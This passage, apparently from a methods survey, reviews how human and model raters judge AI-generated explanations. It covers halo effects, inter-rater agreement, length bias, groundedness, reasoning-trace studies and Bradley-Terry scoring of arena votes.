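Wijekoon and colleagues also sorted the statements under four headings: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. They suggest that designers use the separate scores to find out what to improve. They tested the headings with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why ratings of different statements are correlated. One factor dominated, though each statement was also strongly linked to its own heading. Wijekoon and colleagues don't report whether four headings fit the data better than one, so a low score for utility may mean little more than that people disliked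 the whole exchange. Narrower scales can have more clearly distinct parts. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), which measures only how well people understand the data a model takes as input, reports a good fit for two factors in each of its two versions.

### One overall rating or several

An overall rating reflects everything the rater cares about, including qualities the researcher forgot to list, but it doesn't show what was wrong with a poor explanation. Separate ratings for each quality can show this, although they take longer and the list of qualities is never complete.

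Kamoda and colleagues collected both and worked out how they relate. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with two answers by people and two by ChatGPT as it was in May 2023. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers. They scored factuality and overall acceptability from 0 to 3, with 3 as the ideal, and amount of information and formality from −1 to 1, with 0 as the ideal. Fitting a weighted average to these ratings gives

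acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × *a* − 0.739 × *b* − 0.335 × *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the distances of factuality, information and formality from their ideal scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Take an answer with a factuality of 2 that has too little information and the right tone. Its *a* is 1/3, its *b* is 1 and its *c* is 0, so its predicted acceptability is 3 − 0.68 − 0.74 = 1.58. A completely inaccurate answer that is otherwise ideal gets 0.95. On answers not used in the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with people's overall ratings.

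Crowdworkers' ratings of factuality have nearly three times the weight of their ratings of information. The crowdworkers had ten web pages to check the answers against, but they agreed less about factuality than about anything else. They were probably rating plausibility in part. Each person also gave the overall and separate ratings together, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it as more factual for that reason.

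Psychologists call this a halo effect, where one impression colours the ratings of other properties. It is hard to distinguish from a real correlation between the properties. In a study by Domnich and colleagues, 196 people (after exclusions) rated each of 30 explanations of the form "if this detail had been different, the model would have decided otherwise" for overall satisfaction and seven qualities. A single factor accounted for 40.5% of the variation in the ratings of the seven qualities, and feasibility, consistency and trust were all closely tied to it.

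A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could explanations that are good or bad in several ways at once. For example, a suggestion that contradicts itself is also hard to follow. Satisfaction depended most on feasibility and trust, but the other five qualities alone accounted for 58% of its variance, which shows how much the ratings overlap.

The complexity scale ran from too simple (−2) to too complex (2), and people disliked both extremes. An ordinary correlation misses a relationship of that shape, so although complexity seemed unrelated to the other qualities, people may not have been judging it separately.

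To check for a halo, researchers can have each person rate only one property, so that nobody's overall impression spreads from one property's rating to another's. They can also change a single property of the explanation and see whether ratings of the others also change.

### Agreement between raters

Cronbach's alpha concerns the items. To find out whether different people rate the same explanation alike, researchers often use a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose three raters score four explanations:

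| | A | B | C | D | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The statistic compares how much raters differ on the same explanation with how much any two ratings in the table differ:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. The ratings of A are 3, 2 and 1, so the three pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2, and the squares add up to 6. The squares for each of the other explanations also add up to 6, so the total is 24 over 12 pairs, an average of 2. The whole table has 66 possible pairs of ratings, and their squared differences average 168/66 = 2.545. Alpha is 1 − 2/2.545 = 0.21.

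An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The 0.21 here is below 0.67, which Wardatzky and colleagues cite as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. It is low only because the three raters use the scale differently. They all rank D best and A worst, with B and C tied. Subtracting each rater's mean from their scores turns every row into −1, 0, 0, 1 and raises alpha to 1.

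Domnich and colleagues found that real raters differ in this way too, with some groups giving generally high ratings and others generally low ones. A strict rater lowers all the scores equally if everyone rates every explanation, which doesn't bias the comparison. But if each person rates only some of the explanations, a good one can score poorly because its raters were strict. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer avoids this problem.

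Pooling ratings from different scales can also make agreement look better than it is. Kamoda and colleagues report an alpha of 0.74 for all ratings pooled, but only 0.31 for factuality, 0.37 for formality, 0.48 for acceptability and 0.50 for information. The pooled ratings mix formality scores, whose ideal is 0, with factuality scores, whose ideal is 3. Two ratings picked at random therefore tend to be far apart, which inflates the expected disagreement and therefore alpha. Raters who gave every answer a 3 for factuality and a 0 for formality would have a pooled alpha of 1 without having distinguished between any two answers. The separate figures are therefore the ones to use.

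### How many raters an explanation needs

Averaging over more people makes up for noisy ratings. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between explanations. If that share is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings:

reliability of the mean = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.10, the mean of three raters' ratings has a reliability of only 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Reaching 0.70 takes 21 raters, since 21 × 0.10 / (1 + 20 × 0.10) = 2.1/3 = 0.70. Agreement between people was about this low in Wardatzky and colleagues' film-recommendation study, ranging from 0.043 to 0.111. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.043, reaching 0.70 would take 52 raters.

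The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Averaging cannot remove a mistake they share. If all 21 raters believe the museum's half-price story, their mean rating for correctness will be highly reliable but wrong.

### Error or taste

Low agreement doesn't always mean that someone has made a mistake. Suppose A to D are explanations of increasing length, and two raters like detail while the third likes brevity:

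| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 (each) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean of the three | 2.7 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

Krippendorff's alpha is −0.22, and subtracting each rater's mean does not change it. Adding raters with the same mix of tastes would make the averages more precise, but the averages suggest that the four explanations are nearly equal, and none of the three raters thinks they are.

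When raters disagree, asking them the same questions again helps show whether they have different tastes or are making errors. People with different tastes will mostly repeat their earlier answers, while careless raters will contradict theirs. The researcher can also check whether the differences are related to people's backgrounds. In Domnich and colleagues' study, groups with different rating patterns also differed in machine learning experience and medical background. Abarca and colleagues found that experts were more critical than novices of explanations' detail and completeness, although with ten people in each group, the overall difference was not statistically significant.

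What a disagreement between raters means also depends on what they are rating. If they disagree about whether the museum's notice mentions a half-price rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the researcher can settle it by reading the notice. But raters who disagree about whether an explanation is too long may all be right about what suits them, so it is more informative to report each group's ratings separately.

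## Rating studies: which explanations score high

Rating studies usually compare a few ways of producing explanations and report which one scores best. The explanations tend to differ in several respects at once, such as length, wording and accuracy, which makes it harder to tell why one scored best.

### Groundedness that raters could not see

Fact-checkers say they want sources. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) examined whether better-grounded explanations get higher ratings for programming questions. The study used 90 popular Stack Overflow questions and three textbooks on the languages Java, Python and Pharo that cover the same topics. Six language models, all old by now, explained the answers first from memory and then using passages that a search program had found in the textbook.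 The prompt for the second round required them to combine the passages and give a page reference for every statement.

Sovrano and Bacchelli measured groundedness clause by clause:

1. A program splits the explanation into clauses, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.
2. An embedding model converts each clause into a list of numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the clauses in the textbook.
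3. A clause counts as supported if its similarity to some textbook clause is above 0.7, where 1 means practically identical.
4. The score is the share of clauses that count as supported. An explanation with three supported clauses out of eight scores 37.5%.

If the similarity threshold is well below two-thirds, a clause passes merely by mentioning something from the textbook, while at 0.9 hardly anything passes without identical wording. Even at 0.7, a clause can resemble the source without being supported by it. For example, "Residents enter free on Saturdays" is false, but it might well pass because it closely resembles the museum notice's "City residents enter free from Monday to Friday".

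The explanations written without textbook passages had a median score of 0%, even though they answered the questions correctly. With the passages, the medians ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models kept adding information from their training, especially in examples, as when GPT-4o recommended a text converter that the Pharo book never mentions.

Sovrano and Bacchelli suspected that this happens because a good explanation also answers questions the user didn't ask. The search program finds passages only for the main question, so the model fills in the background from memory. Their remedy, chain-of-illocution prompting, finds passages for the background too. A language model first lists the questions that each paragraph of the textbook answers, more than 40,000 for the Java book. When a user asks something, the program picks 25 related questions, searches the textbook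 for passages on each, and keeps the five questions with the best support. The explaining model receives these questions and their passages along with the user's question and the passages found for it. For "What is dependency injection?", the extra questions included what a dependency between classes is.

This raised groundedness by an average of 34% in relative terms, from a low base. The largest gain, 64%, was for the smaller Llama 3 model, which rose from 33% to 55%, so almost half of a typical explanation still lacked support. The gain for GPT-4o was not statistically significant, and its size is unclear because the paper reports 8%, but its medians rise from 22% to 33%, which is a 50% gain.

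To find out whether users would mind the change, Sovrano and Bacchelli recruited 220 people with programming experience. They kept 165, excluding those who had rushed or had given every explanation the top score. Of these, 90 rated explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 rated explanations by GPT-4o. Each person saw six questions, each with three explanations: one from memory, one from ordinary retrieval and one from the new method. Participants rated each explanation from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to recommend it (the measure of satisfaction), how relevant it was, and how correct it was. To judge correctness, they could compare the explanation with the accepted answer on Stack Overflow.

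The new method did not significantly lower any of the three ratings. But the program that displayed the explanations had stripped out all the page references, and participants didn't have the textbooks. They couldn't see that one explanation had more support than another, so their ratings don't measure whether they value groundedness. At most, the ratings reflect whether something else the method changed, such as the choice of background material, bothered participants.

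The lack of a significant drop doesn't prove that satisfaction stayed the same, because a study with too few participants or noisy ratings can miss a real drop. To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers would have to decide in advance on the largest drop they could tolerate, say half a point, and then show that the data rule out anything bigger. Sovrano and Bacchelli calculated how many questions they needed to detect a change in groundedness, but they warn that this calculation doesn't cover their other tests.

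The explanations that the models wrote from memory had almost no measurable support in the textbook, yet neither retrieval method scored significantly higher. Sovrano and Bacchelli note that the models had probably learned good answers to such popular questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations were better grounded than GPT-4o's and got slightly higher satisfaction ratings. However, different people rated the two models, and Sovrano and Bacchelli attribute the difference to weaker answers from GPT-4o.

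Relying only on the retrieved passages could also make an answer worse. When the search program missed a rare mention of the Pharo operator "yourself", the smaller models wrongly answered that it didn't exist, while the larger ones usually answered from their training.

### True, short and last

Wardatzky and colleagues studied explanations of film recommendations. The recommender traced paths through a network of films, genres, actors and viewers. One path led from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and then to the recommended film, *Dark Water*. A language model wrote explanations of such recommendations from prompts that contained different information, so the explanations differed in whether they could be true. The 216 participants each saw one of five kinds of explanation and rated eight examples on six qualities, from 1 to 5. Fourteen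 language models rated explanations of the same kinds.

| What the writing model knew, besides the film | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by models |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is a lay person; the goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The reader is a lay person; the user's viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The user's viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
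| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The model that wrote the top-rated kind of explanation had no facts about the user or the recommender. It made up which films the user had watched or which genres the user liked. Only the explanations in the last row could describe how the recommender had reached its choice.

The first four kinds of explanation scored within 0.14 of each other. Invented reasons did about as well as those based on a real viewing history, so the ratings don't show that people prefer invented reasons to true ones. The path-based explanations scored well below all the others. They averaged a single sentence of about 28 words, and the true reason they gave was often weak, such as that two films are both dramas, which is little reason to recommend the second.

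The ratings of particular qualities are more worrying. Participants gave higher transparency ratings to the two kinds of explanation whose prompts named transparency as the goal, although the model that wrote them had no information about the recommender in either case. Their highest average rating, 3.78, was for the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. They evidently did not notice, or did not mind, that many of the explanations were based on invented facts. They were rating recommendations meant for other people, though, and someone wrongly told that she loves horror films would probably notice the mistake.

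People rated longer explanations higher, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between word count and score. They also gave higher scores to explanations that were harder to read, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and a standard measure of reading ease. For the language-model raters, the correlations were 0.51 for word count and −0.53 for reading ease.

These correlations may be weak evidence about the effect of length itself. People rated 100 explanations, 20 of each kind. Suppose the 20 path-based ones were both the shortest and the lowest rated, and length made no difference among the other 80. The rank correlation would still be about 0.48, close to what Wardatzky and colleagues found. Calculating the correlation within each kind would help separate the effect of length from the other differences between path-based explanations and the rest.

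These raters agreed very little (alpha was between 0.04 and 0.11). As a result, the average of the 17 or so ratings for each explanation has a reliability of only about 0.43 to 0.68 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which is too low to say with confidence which of two similar explanations people liked better. The average for each kind of explanation is much steadier because it is based on more than 300 ratings.

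The language-model raters also ranked the path-based explanations last, but they preferred those based on viewing history alone. They agreed with one another more than people did. A version of xAI's Grok agreed most closely with the human ratings, but its alpha with them, averaged over the six qualities, was only 0.45.

### Other evidence on length

Longer explanations also get higher ratings in some other studies, but not all. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) examined GPT-4's explanations in ELI-Why, a collection of answers to "why" questions, and found that the explanations people judged more readable tended to be longer. The paper suggests that the additional detail and specificity made them clearer.

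*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only weak correlations between answer length and score, at most 0.15. Answers with the highest score were shorter than those scored one point lower, and GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as smaller models trained for the task but gained nothing from it. A language model gave these scores, though, so people might rate the answers differently.

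A positive correlation between length and ratings can mean that raters are biased towards long texts, or that longer texts are better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell which. In its pairs of model outputs, the one designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and annotators preferred it in 66.9% of cases. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. They still conclude that they can't isolate a length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to a set length may change its quality in other ways.

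### Reasoning traces

Raw reasoning traces are long, but people don't rate them highly, so length alone doesn't explain which explanations people like. In Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people rated four kinds of text that accompanied a model's answer. Each question came with a list of facts about a person's life, such as where they had worked and when. One question asked which other employer a man had while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer was the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

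The first kind of text was the raw trace from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. GPT-4o mini wrote the second, a summary of that trace in under 100 words, and the third, a post-hoc explanation. A simple program wrote the fourth, which had one sentence stating how the events were related in time and another copying the relevant fact. Each group of 25 people saw only one kind, so no one could compare one kind with another. Everyone rated five examples from 1 to 5, then rated how demanding the task had been.

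| Statement, shortened | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Program's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
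| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw traces came last on every statement. Their scores were still above the midpoint of 3, so people found them harder to follow than the other texts, but not incomprehensible. Bhambri and colleagues label the last two statements before mental demand "faithfulness", but the statements concern completeness and groundedness. People felt they best understood why the model had reached its conclusion (the third statement) when they read the program's text, which no model had written.

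The paper calls these ratings medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.48, so they are probably averages. The paper also reports no significant difference in mental demand between the raw traces and the summaries, which is surprising given a gap of nearly two points on a five-point scale and 25 people in each group.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. Training on the raw traces produced the most accurate answers in three of the four. The program's text, which readers liked best, was among the worst for training. A trace can therefore be useful for training a model without being pleasant to read, and it may not even need to be correct. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a small Qwen model answered 63.9% of these questions correctly after training on deliberately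 wrong traces paired with right answers, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces. On another set of questions, correct traces worked better.

Interviews suggest why people give raw traces low ratings. Users in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and badly organised, and some wanted a summary. They also lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or followed a side branch. Such detours may be a normal part of solving a problem, but readers have to work out which parts the model later abandoned.

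The questions were also easy, needing only a fact or two from a short list, so a long trace had little to add. On a harder problem, two sentences might leave out steps that readers need. Together, this study and the film study suggest that a single sentence can be too little and pages of self-correction too much, which fits Domnich and colleagues' finding that people disliked both extremes of complexity.

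A longer trace can score well if it is better organised. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted a model to solve school maths problems in separate steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on. The traces were about three times as long as ordinary ones, partly because of hidden formatting marks. In an experiment, 80 people each checked four solutions, two of them wrong, and could send corrections to the model.

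| | Structured trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly as right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions that feedback corrected | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Schröppel used one-sided tests, which checked only whether the structured format scored higher. By a rough calculation, the result for usefulness would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The last row covers 37 people, because not everyone recognised a mistake. People who saw the structured traces found them more useful but were no better at judging the solutions. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure. Since the two versions differed in both length and layout,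 the experiment can't show which one people were responding to.

### Traces that lead other models to the same answer

A trace might also score well because its steps point clearly to one conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* They gave one model's trace to other models and measured consistency, which is how often those models reached the same answer. To prevent copying, they first had another model delete any sentence that stated the answer.

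In a test on medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes, sharing a trace raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%. Three models wrote some of the traces together. Two proposed possible next sentences and the third picked the one that best matched its own predictions, and they repeated this until the trace was finished.

Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers then rated traces for 10 of these problems. The traces came from four sources: GPT-OSS, DAPO-Qwen, and two pairings in which one model was the writer and the other the selector, with the roles reversed in the second. Participants rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them, and how confident they were that they had understood the reasoning. They also ranked the four traces by how understandable they were.

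For clarity, the best joint traces scored about 1.6 points out of 5 higher than GPT-OSS's traces, and DAPO-Qwen's scored about 1.2 points higher. The other joint traces, which GPT-OSS helped write, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-OSS's own. GPT-OSS ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so terse traces may partly explain its lower scores.

Sources whose traces led to more consistent answers also tended to get higher ratings, and ratings tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. This evidence is thin because there were only four sources, and Pal and colleagues urge caution for the same reason. Even if ratings were unrelated to consistency, the two would put four sources in the same order by chance one time in 24. The paper's tiny p-values are for differences between sources, and they are also doubtful because the paper counts 375 pairs of ratings in each comparison, whereas 15 people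 looking at five problems each would provide 75.

Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the ratings, because models that used traces from these four sources all answered between 38% and 40% of the 100 problems correctly. Most of the answers were therefore wrong. A clear trace can consistently lead several models, and perhaps a reader, to the same mistake. Many participants lacked the medical knowledge to catch such a mistake, so Pal and colleagues asked them about clarity instead of having them solve problems.

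### Fluent replies and expert readers

In the studies so far, raters mostly couldn't check an explanation's facts or weren't asked to. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) gave raters the relevant information on screen. It used real conversations in which users asked about an AI system's predictions on loans or diabetes risk and the system replied with fixed templates. An OpenAI model wrote new replies to 20 of the questions from the same information. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people compared the two versions and rated each from 1 to 5, though not all of them completed every question.

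| | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay people: template | Lay people: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups rated the model's replies well above the templates for coherence (which included how well the reply suited the conversation), plausibility and usefulness. The templates were a weak comparison because they were sometimes technical and clumsy, and some of the difference is probably due to the model's smoother writing.

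The experts rated the model's replies as less correct than the templates but more plausible and more useful. Lay people rated the model's replies slightly higher than the templates for correctness, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The model did worst at explaining which factors had most influenced a prediction. The original system showed these in a bar chart, and Feustel and colleagues had flipped its axis to make it easier for lay people to read. The model received the chart as text and sometimes got the direction of the bars wrong, even though the prompt explained it. Experts gave the templates an average of 4.55 for correctness and the model 2.35. Lay people gave them 3.91 and 3.29, a difference that was not significant, and still preferred the model's replies overall.

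Agreement on correctness was close to zero, with an alpha of 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for coherence. Feustel and colleagues calculated these figures from the three raters in each group who agreed most, so agreement among all the raters was probably lower. Agreement was this low even though the raters had been told to count anything not in the supplied information as incorrect, however plausible it sounded. They could check the replies against the source, but they had to do so, and to understand the source well enough to notice errors.

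## Side-by-side choices in datasets and on public platforms

In a paired comparison, a person reads two explanations of the same answer and picks the better one. This can be easier than rating them on a scale, because the person doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. It also doesn't matter if some raters are stricter than others. People may also notice a small difference between two explanations that would both get a 4.

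However, a choice doesn't show whether the preferred explanation is good, or how much better it is than the other, unless researchers ask. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared language-model explanations with highlighted words in a system that identifies fake reviews. People compared the two on six qualities, with 0 meaning "about the same". The language-model explanations did better on all six, averaging 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability. But the answers overlapped too much to rank the qualities with confidence, so a halo effect may persist even when people compare explanations side by side.

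### Model-written and crowdsourced reasons

Wiegreffe and colleagues (2022) had people compare explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with explanations written by crowdworkers. Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, report that people preferred GPT-3's explanations 45.7% of the time on commonsense multiple-choice questions. In their own study, which used the newer GPT-3.5, the figure was 67.2%. (They also report that people preferred the crowdworkers' explanations 37.8% of the time. The two figures add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong.)

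GPT-3.5 had advantages besides being newer. Mishra and colleagues gave it facts from a knowledge database and example explanations written by experts, and prompted it to argue against the wrong options as well as for the right one. Any of these could account for the improvement. GPT-3.5 was also explaining answers that a different system had chosen, so people were not comparing accounts of how that system worked.

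Three crowdworkers judged each of 250 pairs and rated both explanations on seven qualities. Mishra and colleagues report that people preferred the model's explanations for their factuality, sufficiency and convincing refutation of the other options. The researchers inferred these reasons from the ratings; the crowdworkers didn't state them. The ratings were only weakly related to the choices. For the model's explanations, the correlations were 0.29 for factuality and for convincing refutation, 0.28 for sufficiency and 0.08 for conciseness. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation.

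The crowdworkers also didn't agree much about which explanation was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.13. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found values between 0.05 and 0.20. These are about as low as the figures for the film-recommendation ratings, so paired comparisons don't guarantee agreement.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts choices into scores. Each competitor has a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

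P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>))

If two sides have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The scores can be for individual explanations, but on public platforms they are usually for the language models that write the answers.

To find out which properties people value, researchers add the differences between the two texts to the formula:

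P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the amount by which A exceeds B on a property such as length, and each *c* is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If the two models have equal scores and A is one unit ahead on a property with a coefficient of 0.29, then *z* is 0.29, e^0.29 is 1.34, and A's chance of being chosen is 1.34/2.34, or 57%. If A already had a 70% chance for other reasons, the same advantage would raise it to 76%, because it multiplies the odds by 1.34 in both cases. The size of one unit depends on how the researchers measured the difference.

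*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and notes that they often fail in practice. Two of them are that a single score determines preferences and that it makes no difference who is judging. Suppose one reader ranks three explanations A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three explanations the same score, although every reader has a favourite.

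Researchers often can't look for such differences in taste because they don't know who cast each vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data from Arena, the largest comparison platform discussed here, don't identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times.

### Ties, position and larger sets

Many platforms let people declare a tie, and researchers handle ties differently. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* and *OSCAR* (2026), which deals with rankings by language-model raters, count a tie as half a win for each side. Other researchers drop ties, which makes preferences look stronger.

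How ties are counted noticeably changes the win rate in a test from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where a model without web search competed against models with it. The models with search won 126 votes, lost 90 and tied 99. Their win rate is 58% if ties are dropped and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. Treating a vote of "both are bad" as a tie, or excluding it, also loses the information that neither answer was good enough.

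People may favour whichever text they see first, so platforms usually put the two in random order. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found no sign of this bias on Compar:IA, a comparison platform run by the French government, where the first of the two models won 49.94% of 137,293 votes. But they also describe the dataset as balanced by construction, so this figure may be weaker evidence about voters than it seems. Random order prevents a position bias from favouring one kind of explanation overall, but the bias still adds noise to individual votes.

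Comparing every pair of explanations becomes slow as the number of explanations grows, since even four make six pairs. In a best-worst choice, a person sees all four and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D, which settles five of the six pairs and leaves only B against C. A full ranking, like the one Pal and colleagues collected for four reasoning traces, settles all six, though people may have little reason for how they order the middle ones. With either method, the pairwise results come from one person looking at one set, so treating them as separate votes would overstate the evidence.

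The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The chance that A comes first is e^*s*<sub>A</sub> divided by the sum of the same expression for all the explanations being ranked. The model then applies this rule to the remaining explanations for second place, and so on. With only two explanations, it is identical to Bradley-Terry.

### Properties that predict choices

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to infer what people value in explanations from existing votes in two datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, where the public ask their own questions and vote on two anonymous answers. From this dataset, GPT-4o selected 1,367 mathematical and logical questions. The other was MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 test questions on which people had compared models' answers.

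The researchers took 12 properties from earlier work: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo) scored the answers on each property. The paper's three first authors also scored a random sample, and the researchers averaged their scores.

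Li and colleagues then trained a program made of many small decision trees to predict people's choices from the scores. To find out which properties the program relied on, they used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. For example, suppose a program gives an answer a 50% chance of being chosen with no information about it, 70% given only that it is correct, 60% given only that it is plausible, and 75% given both. Correctness adds 20 points if it is considered first and 15 if it is considered second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 17.5. Plausibility adds 10 or 5, so it gets 7.5.

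Li and colleagues repeated this analysis for each dataset with each of the four sets of scores. The table shows how often each property was among the five most influential.

| Property | Chatbot Arena (out of 4) | MT-Bench (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 |
| Informativeness | 3 | 4 (twice as a disadvantage) |
| Plausibility | 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | 2 (once as a disadvantage) | 3 (once as a disadvantage) |
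| Arithmetic accuracy | 2 | 1 |
| Source consistency | 0 | 2 (both as a disadvantage) |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0 |
| Repetition | 1 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that correctness, plausibility and completeness best predict people's choices. The evidence is most consistent for correctness. Plausibility predicted choices well on Chatbot Arena, but it ranked in the top five on MT-Bench only when GPT-4o did the scoring. Also on MT-Bench, conciseness appeared to help an answer when Gemini or OLMo did the scoring but to hurt it when GPT-4o did. The human votes were the same in each case, so the disagreement must come from the scores or the analysis.

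Another problem is that Li and colleagues don't report how often the program's predictions were right. SHAP explains what those predictions depend on, so if the program did little better than guessing, the properties that most influenced them would reveal little about the voters.

The language models' scores are also doubtful. A single prompt asked for all 12 scores at once, which makes a halo effect more likely. In one example from the paper, the answer people chose contained an algebraic error, and the rejected answer only repeated the question. GPT-4o gave the chosen answer full marks on all 12 properties, including correctness. A rater that overlooks errors is partly scoring how correct an answer looks, which is close to plausibility.

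GPT-4o also gave full marks on six properties, including conciseness and source consistency, to the answer that repeated the question. An answer that doesn't try to solve the problem is unlikely to contradict it. This may explain why source consistency, which voters have little reason to dislike, sometimes appeared to be a disadvantage.

The first authors' scores don't depend on a language model, but the authors knew what the study was about and didn't measure how well they agreed with one another. Their scores do support the importance of correctness and completeness, which ranked in the top five for both datasets.

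The strongest systems in the data were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first version of Claude, all long out of date. Correctness can decide a vote only when one answer is more correct than the other. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so other properties would probably decide more of the votes today.

People also voted on whole answers, so someone who checked only the final result would still have made correctness look like something people value in explanations.

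The result for faithfulness can't be interpreted. Li and colleagues define it as support from "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence", which combines faithfulness with groundedness. The raters saw only the text, so at best they could judge groundedness. Faithfulness appeared in the top five once, with OLMo's scores for Chatbot Arena, but neither this nor its absence elsewhere shows whether voters valued an accurate account of the model.

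Li and colleagues also used the language models' scores to rank the systems separately on each property. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency, although GPT-4 is generally the stronger model. An overall ranking would hide such differences, but the separate rankings depend on how reliable the language models' scores are.

### Citations in Search Arena

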